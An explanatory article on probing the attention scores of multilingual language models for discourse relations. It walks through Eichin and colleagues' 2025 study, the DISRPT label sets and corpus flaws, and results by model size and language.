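# Probing the intermediate layers of multilingual language models for discourse relations and other language-independent knowledge

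## What are discourse relations, layers and probes?

A discourse relation is a link in meaning between two stretches of text, such as when one gives the cause of the other, contrasts with it or states a condition for it. A multilingual language model, a neural network that predicts text in many languages, can write paragraphs whose sentences are linked in these ways. Researchers want to know where in the model these relations are represented, and whether they are represented in the same form for all its languages. To find out, they usually use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one property of a text from the model's internal values. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed 23 models on text in 13 languages and concluded that knowledge of discourse generalises across languages best in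 the intermediate layers, those away from both ends of the model. Interpreting this finding requires understanding how the model works and what a probe can detect.

### Discourse relations

When most readers see "He studied hard. He passed.", they assume that he passed because he studied, although no word marks this discourse relation. Putting "so" between the sentences makes it explicit. Webber, Prasad and colleagues call the relation Result, where the first part gives the reason and the second its effect, in *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, the guide to a large corpus of Wall Street Journal articles with hand-labelled relations. A different connecting word can change the relation even when the two clauses stay the same. With "yet", the relation is Concession, where one part leads the reader to expect a consequence and the other denies it. "He studied hard, yet he passed"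 therefore makes the reader look for a reason to expect that hard study would lead to failure. "He studied hard because he passed" reverses the causal link, so that an earlier pass motivated him to study. It can also mean that the speaker infers from the pass that he must have studied, and Webber and colleagues label that relation separately.

Words and phrases like "so", "yet" and "because" are connectives. A relation is explicit if a connective marks it and implicit if the reader has to infer it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a pair of sentences that readers link without effort: "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference." They note that if the second sentence were "She likes spinach", readers would start inventing explanations, such as a spinach shortage in France. To label an implicit relation in the Penn corpus, annotators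 first choose a connective that could go between the two sentences, then label its sense. In the exam-taker example, they would probably choose "so".

A connective does not always determine the relation. As Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) point out in *GDTB*, "since" can introduce either a cause or a time. But a connective narrows the choice, and automatic classifiers find explicit relations considerably easier than implicit ones. The share of explicit relations varies with where they occur and with the language. Webber and colleagues count 16,905 explicit and 6,188 implicit relations within single sentences, but 7,330 explicit and 15,544 implicit relations between sentences. Jurafsky and Martin report that connectives mark 47% of relations in English and only 22% in Chinese. A classifier that had learned only to spot connectives would have far fewer cues in Chinese, so a gap in accuracy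 between two languages may come from how often writers mark relations rather than from what the model knows. Theories of discourse, or frameworks, complicate matters further because each has its own labels and annotation rules.

### How a language model processes text

Eichin and colleagues studied decoder-only transformers, the design behind almost all leading open models. These models start from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each one a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, usually between 12 and 96. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it. In a model with 32 layers, every token has 32 hidden states, and the intermediate layers are roughly the middle half, layers 9 to 24.

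Two kinds of component do the work inside a layer. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Apart from a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, set out, the update is

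new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

An attention head computes a weighted sum. At token *i* it derives a "query" vector *q* from the current state, and it compares that query with a "key" vector *k* from each token *j* up to and including *i*:

weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the key vectors and the softmax function turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes a third vector from each token, its "value", and adds these up in proportion to the weights. At the last word of "He studied hard, so he passed", a head might put 0.5 on "studied", 0.3 on "so" and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other tokens. What it adds to the state of "passed" would then draw mainly on "studied". An attention score, in the sense used here, is this final weight. (Jurafsky and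 Martin keep the word "score" for the raw number that goes into the softmax.) Each layer has many heads, with different learned weights, and so gives many attention scores for the same pair of tokens.

The attention heads of a decoder-only model draw only on the current token and earlier ones. The hidden state of "studied" is therefore the same whether the text continues "so he passed" or "yet he passed", and any trace of the discourse relation has to appear at later tokens. Information moves between token positions only through attention, so Eichin and colleagues probed attention scores instead of hidden states, the more common choice.

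After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the latest token to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all these computations, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The text isn't labeled with relations such as "cause" or "concession". If the model learns to distinguish them, it does so because the distinction helps it predict the next token. For example, after "He studied hard, yet he", the word "failed" is more likely than "passed".

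This design is not specific to any language. A model becomes multilingual when a single set of parameters is trained on text in many languages, and models vary in how multilingual they are. Of the languages in the data that Eichin and colleagues used, the developers of Llama 3 list 54% as supported, those of Qwen2.5 list 77%, and those of Emma500 list all of them. Eichin and colleagues also included Phi-4 as a monolingual model for comparison. Because the languages share parameters, a model can learn one pattern for "cause" and use it in every language, but it could also learn one pattern for English and an unrelated one for Turkish.

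### Probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and its standard form, in work on networks that classify images. Related experiments are slightly older: Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, traces them to studies of word vectors in 2015. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. The comparison fits because the reading leaves the model as it was. The experimenter freezes the model, runs labelled examples through it, stores the hidden state *h* of each example at one layer, and fits the classifier

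p(*y* | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

Here *y* is the property to predict, *W* is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible answer, and *b* is a vector of offsets. Only *W* and *b* change during training. The result is the probe's accuracy on examples that were not in its training data.

Hidden states in real models have hundreds or thousands of components. Suppose there were just two, *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂), and that the probe has to tell cause from contrast. Suppose also that fitting has produced the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for *W*, and (−0.5, 0.5) for *b*. The score for cause is then *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5, and the score for contrast is the same number with its sign reversed. A sentence pair with hidden state (3, 1) gets 1.5 for cause and −1.5 for contrast. Softmax raises *e* to each of these powers, which gives 4.48 and 0.22, and divides by the total: the probability of cause is 4.48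 / 4.70, or 0.95. Four new sentence pairs might come out like this:

| Hidden state | True relation | Score for cause | Score for contrast | Probability of cause | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | cause | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.95 | cause |
| (1.2, 1) | cause | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | contrast (wrong) |
| (1, 2) | contrast | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | contrast |
| (0, 2) | contrast | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0.01 | contrast |

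The accuracy is 75%. The two scores are equal along the straight line *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 0.5, and the probe predicts "cause" on one side of it and "contrast" on the other. A linear probe can only separate two relations with a straight line or, when there are more than two components, a flat surface.

The experimenter then takes the hidden states of the same sentences at the next layer, fits a new probe, and might get 80% accuracy. Researchers typically place a probe after every layer of a language model, as *LPASS* (2025), a study of detecting security flaws in code, describes. The plot of accuracy against layer number is called the layer-wise curve.

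Alain and Bengio drew such a curve for ResNet-50, an image classifier. After the first of its 16 blocks of layers, a probe gave the wrong category for 94% of the test images; after the eighth the error was 77%, and after the last it was 31%. At first sight this is odd. A network cannot gain information about a picture on the way up, because each layer has only the output of earlier layers to work on. Their answer is that a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can get at the information, which is a different thing from how much there is. They illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help anyone to run away in time. (A single token's hidden state in a transformer can also gain information in the literal sense, since attention brings in material from other tokens.)

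The probes' steady improvement with depth in ResNet-50 is no reason to expect the same in language models. ResNet-50 was trained on the same classification task that the probes performed, and its last step is a linear classifier, so the categories had to be easy to separate by the final layers. Next-token prediction doesn't require this of discourse relations. A probe might identify them most accurately at layer 12 of 32 and less accurately at layer 32, where the hidden state is used to choose the next word.

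Some probes have a hidden layer of their own, which lets them draw curved boundaries. Suppose cause sits at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and contrast at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the cause points from the contrast points, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. A probe with a hidden layer can first compute two intermediate numbers, tanh(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) and tanh(−*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1), where the function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Their sum is about −0.23 at both cause points and −1.52 at both contrast points, so a cut-off at −1 classifies all four correctly.

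So a linear probe can miss a property that is there, and low accuracy is poor evidence of absence. A more flexible probe can succeed by doing some of the computation itself. In the example, it combined two numbers that the model had kept separate. With enough capacity, it can also memorise its training examples. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest adequate probe and being cautious when only a non-linear one succeeds. Experimenters can also run control tasks, which train the probe on arbitrary labels, to see how much it can learn by itself. The caution about non-linear probes applies to the main discourse results, because the probe of Eichin and colleagues has a hidden layer with tanh units.

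### Readable, shared and used

Belinkov complains that papers on probing often refer to the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining these terms. This vagueness is a serious problem for multilingual models because it conflates three claims that need different evidence.

A property is readable from a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer for new examples in the language the probe was trained on. If the toy probe's sentences above were in English, it shows this only for English.

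A property is shared if the layer represents it in the same form in several languages. Probes may be able to read a property in each language even if it is not shared. Suppose the English states are (3, 1) for cause and (1, 2) for contrast, as in the table, and the Turkish states are reversed, with cause at (1, 2) and contrast at (3, 1). A probe trained on Turkish would separate the Turkish pair perfectly, but the English probe would get both wrong. If the Turkish states were instead (4, 3) for cause and (2, 4) for contrast, the English probe would label both correctly even though none of the four points coincide, because in both languages a larger value of *h*₁ − *h*₂ goes with cause. This common line of variation is called a shared direction, and it can exist even when the hidden states of the two languages lie far apart. The natural test for sharing is cross-lingual transfer, in which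 the probe is trained in some languages and its accuracy is measured in one not used in training.

A property is used if the model's output depends on it. Even perfect transfer doesn't show this, because the probe is given only the stored hidden states and not what the model does with them afterwards. A layer may contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, a probe might identify the concession in "He studied hard, yet he" with complete confidence while the model's preference for "failed" depends on something else, such as how often "failed" occurs near "yet" in its training text. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers change an internal value and check whether the output changes. One way to do this is activation patching, which replaces the value with one from another run.

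## How can discourse annotations be compared across languages and theories?

A probe can only predict labels that appear in its training data. Suppose annotators label a causal relation "Contingency.Cause" in English and "cause-effect" in Russian. A probe trained on the English examples can't predict "cause-effect", so it gets every Russian cause wrong, even if the model represents causes identically in the two languages. Training one probe on both languages doesn't help, because it would have to distinguish the languages to choose between two labels for the same relation, and it could reach high accuracy without any shared representation. Testing for shared representations therefore requires one label per relation across all languages, which theories of discourse don't supply.

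### Four ways to annotate a condition

Annotators who follow Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) divide a text into units, usually clauses, and join these into a tree that covers the whole text. In "If it rains, we will stay at home. Otherwise we will go to the beach," they link "if it rains" to "we will stay at home" with a label such as Condition. The linked pair then forms a single unit, to which they can attach the "otherwise" sentence. RST defines its relations by the intentions of the writer or speaker (Braud, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *The DISRPT 2023 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*).

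Annotators following the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) find the connective "if", mark the two stretches of text it links, and give it the sense Contingency.Condition. They record "otherwise" in a separate entry and don't build a tree.

In Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), the annotation is a graph, and the label here would be Conditional. SDRT defines its relations in formal logic, so the definition can make explicit that the speaker asserts neither that it will rain nor that anyone will stay at home. The fourth framework, discourse dependencies (DEP), keeps RST's relations and its rules for dividing text but has no nodes for combined units. An arrow links the two clauses directly, and the "otherwise" sentence has to attach to a single clause.

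DISRPT (Discourse Relation Parsing and Treebanking), a series of shared tasks in which teams test their systems on the same data, converts all of these annotations into one format. Each line holds two linked units in text order, the relation's label, and its direction. This format discards the trees and graphs, but it lets every corpus supply data for the task of naming the relation between two units known to be linked.

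Corpora in the common format still use different labels. Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025), in their overview of the latest round, *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*, counted 191 labels in the 2023 data, with almost no overlap between frameworks, even after the organisers had cut the number from 350. (Other counts of the 2023 labels are 163 and 306, probably because they differ in how finely they divide the relations.) Some labels differ only in name, such as Concession in one corpus and Comparison.Concession in another. Label sets also differ in detail, even within a framework. The PDTB-style corpora had between 9 and 23 labels each, and the RST corpora between 14 and 32, so knowing a corpus's framework isn't enough to know its labels. Metheniti, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot learning for multilingual discourse relation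 classification*, found that differences between label sets were the biggest obstacle to transfer between corpora, and they warn that a shared framework name may hide important disagreements.

### Seventeen labels

Eichin and colleagues needed a single set of labels for their probes, so they mapped the labels of every corpus to 17 new ones. They adapted the top-level groups from a 2015 proposal by Farah Benamara and Maite Taboada and added relations common in dialogue, such as interruptions and corrections. In the table and below, capitals mark the new labels.

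| Group | Labels | Examples of original labels |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPORAL | TEMPORAL | Sequence (RST); Temporal.Synchronous and Temporal.Asynchronous (PDTB); Flashback (SDRT) |
| STRUCTURING | STRUCTURING | List, Joint and Organization-Heading (RST); Expansion.Disjunction (PDTB); Parallel (SDRT) |
| THEMATIC | FRAMING, ATTRIBUTION, MODE, REFORMULATION, COMPARISON, ELABORATION | Background becomes FRAMING; Manner becomes MODE; Summary becomes REFORMULATION |
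| CAUSAL-ARGUMENTATIVE | CAUSAL, ADVERSATIVE, EXPLANATION, EVALUATION, CONTINGENCY, ENABLEMENT | Contrast and Concession become ADVERSATIVE; Conditional and Unless become CONTINGENCY; Purpose becomes ENABLEMENT |
| TOPIC-MANAGEMENT | TOPIC-ADJUSTMENT, TOPIC-CHANGE, TOPIC-COMMENT | Correction becomes TOPIC-ADJUSTMENT; Expansion.Conjunction (PDTB) becomes TOPIC-CHANGE; question and answer become TOPIC-COMMENT |

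For the rain example the scheme works well. All four frameworks have a label for conditions, and all of these end up in CONTINGENCY. (The name is a trap for anyone who knows the PDTB, where Contingency also includes causes.)

Other mergers are harder to defend. PDTB annotators use Expansion.Conjunction for clauses that add to each other, as in "The shop cut its prices, and it opened two new branches." The unified scheme labels this TOPIC-CHANGE, which Eichin and colleagues define as a shift or drift in topic between large stretches of text, but the example contains no such shift. Worse, an RST annotator would probably call the same relation List or Joint, which both map to STRUCTURING. The same relation can therefore get two different labels depending on the framework used to annotate it, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

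The single label STRUCTURING covers the relations between items in a list, between alternatives joined by "or", and between a heading and the text below it. But CAUSAL and EXPLANATION are separate labels, even though their definitions overlap. CAUSAL applies when a cause "leads to or explains" an effect, and EXPLANATION when one situation provides the "reason, explanation, or justification" for another. "He passed because he studied hard" seems to satisfy both.

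Merging also limits what a probe can show. "He studied hard, yet he failed" denies an expectation, while "He passed, whereas she failed" only compares two facts. Both are labelled ADVERSATIVE, so a probe trained on these labels can't show whether the model distinguishes concession from contrast. The labels also merge "if" with "unless", and simultaneous events with sequential ones. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge losing some of the detail in RST and the PDTB. They also point out that relabelling can't fix differences in how the frameworks divide text into units, which matter particularly for ATTRIBUTION, the link between a statement and its source. RST, SDRT and DEP corpora include it as a relation, but PDTB annotators record it separately, and DISRPT omits those records.

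### The 2023 data

The probes of Eichin and colleagues used the DISRPT data of 2023, which contain 224,281 relations in 13 languages. Adding up the corpora by language gives these totals:

| Language | Relations | Share | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 119,970 | 53.5% | RST, PDTB, SDRT, DEP |
| Russian | 34,566 | 15.4% | RST |
| Portuguese | 16,877 | 7.5% | RST, PDTB |
| Mandarin Chinese | 15,673 | 7.0% | RST, PDTB, DEP |
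| Thai | 10,865 | 4.8% | PDTB |
| Farsi | 5,191 | 2.3% | RST |
| Basque | 3,825 | 1.7% | RST |
| Turkish | 3,762 | 1.7% | PDTB |
| Spanish | 3,741 | 1.7% | RST |
| French | 3,338 | 1.5% | SDRT |
| German | 2,665 | 1.2% | RST |
| Dutch | 2,264 | 1.0% | RST |
| Italian | 1,544 | 0.7% | PDTB |

English dominates the data, and its largest corpus, the PDTB, alone contains more relations than all the corpora of any other language. A joint probe trained on these data without reweighting the languages, as this one was, learns mostly from English.

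As the last column shows, ten of the 13 languages are annotated in only one framework, so a difference between two languages may really be a difference between two annotation schemes. For example, the shop sentence would be labelled STRUCTURING in Russian and TOPIC-CHANGE in Turkish. A probe trained on Russian would therefore get the Turkish example wrong, even if the model represented the relation identically in both languages. A joint probe could get both right by recognising the language first. These differences in labelling can therefore make transfer between languages look worse than it is and make joint training look better than it is.

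Accuracy also varies between frameworks. In *CLaC at DISRPT 2025*, Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa-Large, on the later 2025 data and got 76% of relations right in SDRT corpora but only 60% in RST corpora. Genre may also explain some of the gap, since the corpora range from online chat to scientific abstracts. The Thai corpus also has an advantage because its annotators labelled only explicit relations.

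### The 2025 revision

For the 2025 shared task, the organisers added Czech, Polish and Nigerian Pidgin, which brought the total to 39 datasets in 16 languages. They also added two frameworks, ISO 24617-8 and enhanced RST (eRST). ISO 24617-8 is an international standard that labels each relation and can also assign roles to its two parts. Unlike RST, which allows a single tree, eRST allows several relations at once and links relations to the signals that mark them. These signals include connectives and other cues such as repeated words, as Zeldes (2024) describes in *New discourse parsing framework*.

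Five discourse experts drew up another list of 17 labels, partly inspired by that of Eichin and colleagues: ALTERNATION, ATTRIBUTION, CAUSE, COMMENT, CONCESSION, CONDITION, CONJUNCTION, CONTRAST, ELABORATION, EXPLANATION, FRAME, MODE, ORGANIZATION, PURPOSE, QUERY, REFORMULATION and TEMPORAL. They split STRUCTURING into CONJUNCTION, ALTERNATION and ORGANIZATION, and separated CONTRAST from CONCESSION. The shop sentence is now CONJUNCTION whether an RST or a PDTB annotator labelled it. The fix matters because CONJUNCTION makes up 17.5% of the relations in the part of the training data that Turk and colleagues counted, second only to ELABORATION.

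Some labels in the new list group dissimilar relations. CONJUNCTION also includes RST's Topic-Shift and Topic-Drift, so changes of topic share a label with relations marked by "and". QUERY covers questions and answers but also interpretations, which need not involve a question. The organisers call the mapping "not completely satisfying". Only eight datasets contain all 17 labels.

Even when corpora use the same labels, annotators may apply them slightly differently, as Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*. If these differences were large, knowing which corpus an example comes from should help a system. When the team removed the names of the language, corpus and framework from their system's input, accuracy changed little on many corpora and rose on some, although it fell by more than five points on one German and one Chinese corpus. This is some evidence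 that the differences are small, but it isn't conclusive, because a system could often guess the corpus from the text.

The system of Ju and colleagues won the relation task with a mean accuracy of 71.19% when the organisers reran it. The team fine-tuned a slightly shortened version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, and gave it the surrounding sentences and the annotated direction of each relation. Direction mattered most, and without it accuracy fell by more than four points on 32 of the 38 corpora with relation labels. The score therefore measures what a model can learn to do with fine-tuning and this extra information, whereas a probe tests what is already present in a frozen model. The mean also gives every corpus equal weight, so 148 Czech test examples count as much as 6,018 from English dialogues about the game Minecraft. Accuracy ranged from 50% in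 Basque to 97% in Thai.

In 2023, the best mean accuracy was 62.36%, nine points lower than in 2025. The difference is not a direct measure of progress because the label sets differ. In 2023, a system that took two simultaneous events in the English PDTB for successive ones made an error. In 2025, both relations are labelled TEMPORAL, so the same confusion is not an error. The datasets also changed, as did the division of the PDTB into training and test articles. Accuracies under the labels of Eichin and colleagues are on yet another scale, since confusing contrast with concession is an error in the 2025 task but not under their labels.

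### Two faults in the 2023 data

The PDTB and the largest older RST corpus, the RST Discourse Treebank, both consist of Wall Street Journal articles, and all but four of the 385 articles in the RST corpus are also in the PDTB. Until 2025, each corpus had its own split into training and test articles, so an article could be in the training part of one and the test part of the other. This leaks test data into training for a probe trained on both corpora, though it is harmless for a system trained on one at a time. A frozen model computes the same internal values each time it processes the same article in the same way. If annotators in both corpora linked the same two clauses, the probe could therefore receive almost the same values in training and testing, and rely on memorized examples.

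About 92% of the PDTB's articles were in its training set in 2023, so most of the RST corpus's 38 test articles were probably among them. This leak could raise a joint probe's accuracy in English and exaggerate English's lead over other languages, but it would help only where the two corpora's labels agree. A probe that had learned the label TOPIC-CHANGE from the PDTB would be wrong if the RST label was STRUCTURING. For 2025, Braud and colleagues split the shared articles the same way in both corpora and enlarged the PDTB's test set from 91 to 180 articles.

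The other fault was in the science section of the Russian corpus, which the organisers removed after one of the corpus's creators told them its annotations were faulty. The 2023 overview by Braud and colleagues had already described scientific papers in which a whole list of references formed one enormous unit. Removing the section reduced the corpus from 34,566 relations to 25,095. The best score for finding the boundaries between units rose from 85.6 to 92.5 out of 100, which the organisers attribute to the removal.

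The roughly 9,500 lost relations outnumber the German, Dutch and Italian ones combined. Wrong labels on that scale could blur a joint probe's decision boundaries for every language, and those in the test data would make correct answers count as errors. If the faults followed a pattern, the probe could instead learn it in training and score well on Russian by repeating it. Both the leak and the Russian errors affect the probes at every layer, so they are more likely to distort the level of accuracy and the gaps between languages than the position of the best layer.

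## What did probing 23 language models for discourse relations find?

The most accurate probe predicted the right discourse relation 58.2% of the time, averaged over the 26 datasets. It used the attention scores of Aya-23-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Eichin and colleagues compared the overall accuracy of all 23 models, but they analyzed languages, layers and errors only for Aya-23-35B, so their conclusion about the intermediate layers rests on one model.

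### From attention scores to a relation label

The model processes a whole document in one forward pass, running the text through all its layers once without generating anything. The experimenters keep the attention scores of every head in every layer and ignore the output. For Aya-23-35B, they split documents of more than 3,400 tokens into overlapping windows to save memory. Across all models, fewer than 0.2% of the relations did not fit into any window, and the experimenters assigned these the average values of the others. A single pass covers every relation in a window, and the scores also reflect the text before the two linked spans.

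Each pair of spans then has to become a list of numbers of fixed length, however many words the spans contain. For every head, Eichin and colleagues keep three numbers:

*c* = the highest score from any token in the second span to any token in the first

*d*₁ = the highest score between tokens within the first span

*d*₂ = the highest score between tokens within the second span.

Suppose the two spans are "He studied hard" and "so he passed", and one head, at "passed", puts 0.5 on "studied" and 0.3 on "so", while at the second "he" it puts 0.6 on the first "He". Then *c* is 0.6, which comes from the pronoun, and the 0.5 that connects passing with studying is lost. If no score within "so he passed" is higher than 0.3, *d*₂ is 0.3. The probe gets these maxima but not the words that produced them. Averaging the scores instead lowered accuracy, to 54.2% for Aya-23-35B, and giving the probe both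 averages and maxima raised accuracy only to 58.4%.

With three numbers per head, the length of the full list is 3 × layers × heads per layer. Aya-23-35B has 40 layers with 64 heads each, so its list has 3 × 40 × 64 = 7,680 entries. A probe of a single layer uses 3 × 64 = 192 entries.

The classifier has two layers of its own:

*y* = σ(*W*₂ tanh(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁) + *b*₂).

Here *a* is the list of attention maxima, *W*₁ turns it into 512 intermediate values, and *W*₂ turns those into one output for each of the 17 labels. σ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. For Aya-23-35B, *W*₁ alone contains 3.9 million weights. During training, mistakes on rare relations count for more, so if one relation has a hundredth as many examples as another, each of its examples counts ten times as much. All accuracies are averages over five training runs.

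The probe is nonlinear and reads attention scores instead of hidden states, and both choices limit what its success can show. Because of the tanh step, high accuracy doesn't imply that flat boundaries separate the relations, and it can't establish a shared direction in the model's vector space. With millions of weights, the probe could also learn different rules for different languages or corpora. Attention scores measure how strongly a head draws on a token but not what information it takes from that token, so the probe would miss any difference between two relations that produce the same scores while the heads pass on different information. The layer numbers also don't line up exactly with those of hidden-state studies, since the attention scores in layer 15 of 40 depend on the hidden states that come out of layer 14.

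Information can pass between the two spans only through attention, though Eichin and colleagues don't assume that all discourse processing happens there. A test of the three kinds of number raises doubts about how much the probe relies on links between the spans. For Aya-23-35B, the between-span scores alone gave 53.7%, and the within-span scores gave 45.5%. Scores within the second span can reflect the first one indirectly, because its tokens already carry information from the earlier text. Still, a simpler explanation is that some heads react strongly to a word like "if" or to a question mark, which is often enough to guess the relation.

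### Size, languages and the number of heads

Accuracy rose with model size. It went from 42.0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 56.9% at 73 billion among the Qwen2.5 models, and from 46.3% at 1.2 billion to 56.1% at 71 billion among the Llama 3 models. Eichin and colleagues call the increase log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size raises accuracy by roughly the same amount. But larger models usually also have more attention heads, and each extra head adds three numbers to the probe's input. The table lists the accuracies alongside the head counts from the models' published specifications.

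| Model | Parameters (billions) | Heads in all layers | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 35 | 2,560 | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 5,120 | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.6 | 5,120 | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.7 | 1,920 | 54.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 23.6 | 1,280 | 52.2% |
| Phi-4 | 14.7 | 1,600 | 51.6% |
| EMMA-500 | 6.7 | 1,024 | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 1,024 | 50.1% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 7.1 | 960 | 43.8% |
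| BLOOM-3B | 3.0 | 960 | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 336 | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 336 | 42.0% |

Some of the apparent benefit of size may come from the probe's input, which is longer for models with more attention heads, and not from larger models encoding discourse better. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models have the same number of heads and the same accuracy, although one is three times the size of the other. The two BLOOM models with 960 heads are less than a point apart. Mistral-Small-24B is larger than Qwen2.5-14B but has fewer heads, and it scored lower. The number of heads can't be the whole explanation, since Aya-23-35B scored higher than two models with twice as many.

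BLOOM is the clearest exception to the trend. All five of its versions stayed below 44%, even though their developers meant them to be multilingual. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this may be due to BLOOM's smaller amount of training data, the way it splits words into tokens, and its limited coverage of the 13 languages. Coverage is unlikely to be the main reason, because by their count Llama 3 supports the same share of these languages, 54%, and did much better. The probe may also suit BLOOM badly. BLOOM penalizes distance in its attention scores, so the scores may carry less information about discourse even if the hidden states carry just as much.

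Phi-4, the model that supports only English, scored 2.9 points below Qwen2.5-14B, which has the same number of parameters. Eichin and colleagues take this as a sign that multilingual training matters. The evidence is weak because the models' training data also differs in other ways and Phi-4 has fewer heads. Phi-4's probe also got 78.4% in Thai. Either the model picked up some Thai in training, or finding the connectives that mark every relation in the Thai corpus takes little knowledge of Thai.

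EMMA-500 is somewhat better evidence for multilingual training. Its developers further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text in 546 languages, and its probe scored 1.2 points higher than the probe of Llama-3.1-8B, a newer and larger model. The gap was 0.6 points in a second set of runs with the same kind of input, so the advantage is small.

### A weak reference system and a strong one

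For comparison, Eichin and colleagues trained DisCoDisCo, which won the relation task in the 2021 DISRPT round. It fine-tunes an encoder, a language model that reads text in both directions, to classify pairs of spans. The original system also used hand-crafted features. Ju and colleagues list ten, including the genre of the document, the distance between the spans and whether they have the same speaker.

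A single DisCoDisCo model for all the data, built on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa-base, reached 47.9%. Fourteen of the 23 probes did better, including the Llama-3.2-3B probe, which reached 49.1%. Separate DisCoDisCo models for each dataset averaged 65.7%, higher than any probe.

47.9% is a low score to beat. Turk and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder on the 2025 training data pooled from different corpora, leaving out examples that require a subscription. It got 65.4% of the relations in the development data right, with the same kind of examples left out. The two studies use different corpora and labels, and Turk and colleagues count every relation equally, while Eichin and colleagues average over datasets. When every relation counts equally, the Aya-23-35B probe gets 61.6% right, or 15,803 of 25,646 test relations. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model with less than 1% of Aya's parameters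 may therefore do as well as the probe or better.

Fine-tuning makes a great difference, however. When Turk and colleagues froze XLM-RoBERTa-base and trained only the classifier on top, accuracy was 33.3%. The Aya-23-35B probe also used a frozen model. Its result shows that attention scores contain a good deal of information about discourse relations, but the fact that it beat the joint DisCoDisCo model adds little further evidence of this.

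### Probes for one language and for thirteen

Eichin and colleagues trained additional Aya-23-35B probes on single languages and on groups of related languages, then tested each probe in every language. The table shows three of the results for each language. Where a language has several datasets, its accuracy is the unweighted average across them.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 13 | Trained on English |
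|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 86.6% | 83.4% | 22.4% |
| Portuguese | 61.4% | 64.7% | 48.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 60.6% | 62.6% | 39.6% |
| English | 58.5% | 60.2% | 58.5% |
| Russian | 57.4% | 58.6% | 44.7% |
| Spanish | 53.7% | 61.3% | 49.0% |
| French | 49.0% | 50.7% | 45.3% |
| Farsi | 47.3% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| Italian | 47.1% | 50.9% | 16.4% |
| Turkish | 46.9% | 53.8% | 37.3% |
| German | 43.4% | 43.3% | 28.5% |
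| Basque | 39.9% | 39.3% | 24.8% |
| Dutch | 39.6% | 41.3% | 31.6% |

Joint training improved accuracy in ten languages, with the largest gains in Spanish and Turkish. It made almost no difference in German and Basque, and it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points in Thai. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the joint probe benefits from discourse patterns that the languages share, although a joint probe can improve for other reasons too. They contrast this with DisCoDisCo, which lost 17.8 points when they trained it jointly. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the separate DisCoDisCo models used different encoders for different datasets, and switching to a joint model also changed the encoder for many of them.

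They attribute the Thai result to the corpus being fairly large and containing only news and explicit relations. A probe trained only on Thai can rely on Thai connectives, and adding examples of implicit relations from other languages would interfere with this. DisCoDisCo complicates this explanation, because Thai is the only dataset on which joint training helped it, raising its score from 84.3% to 90.6%.

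Eichin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the Basque result. The more convincing one is that most of the models, including Aya-23-35B, don't list Basque as a supported language. BLOOM-7B1, which does support Basque, scored 30.2% on it against 29.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, despite trailing Llama by six points overall. The Basque corpus itself isn't unusually hard, since the DisCoDisCo model for Basque reached 62.4%, 23 points above the joint probe. The other suggested reason is that Basque is a language isolate, meaning that it has no known relatives. This is less convincing because Turkish has no relatives in the data either, and it gained 6.9 points from joint training.

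Training on related languages often helped. A probe trained on data from all the Indo-European languages outperformed the single-language probes by 2.5 points in Portuguese, 6.5 in Spanish and 3.1 in Italian. The best probe for German was trained on German, Dutch and English together, though its advantage was only 0.8 points.

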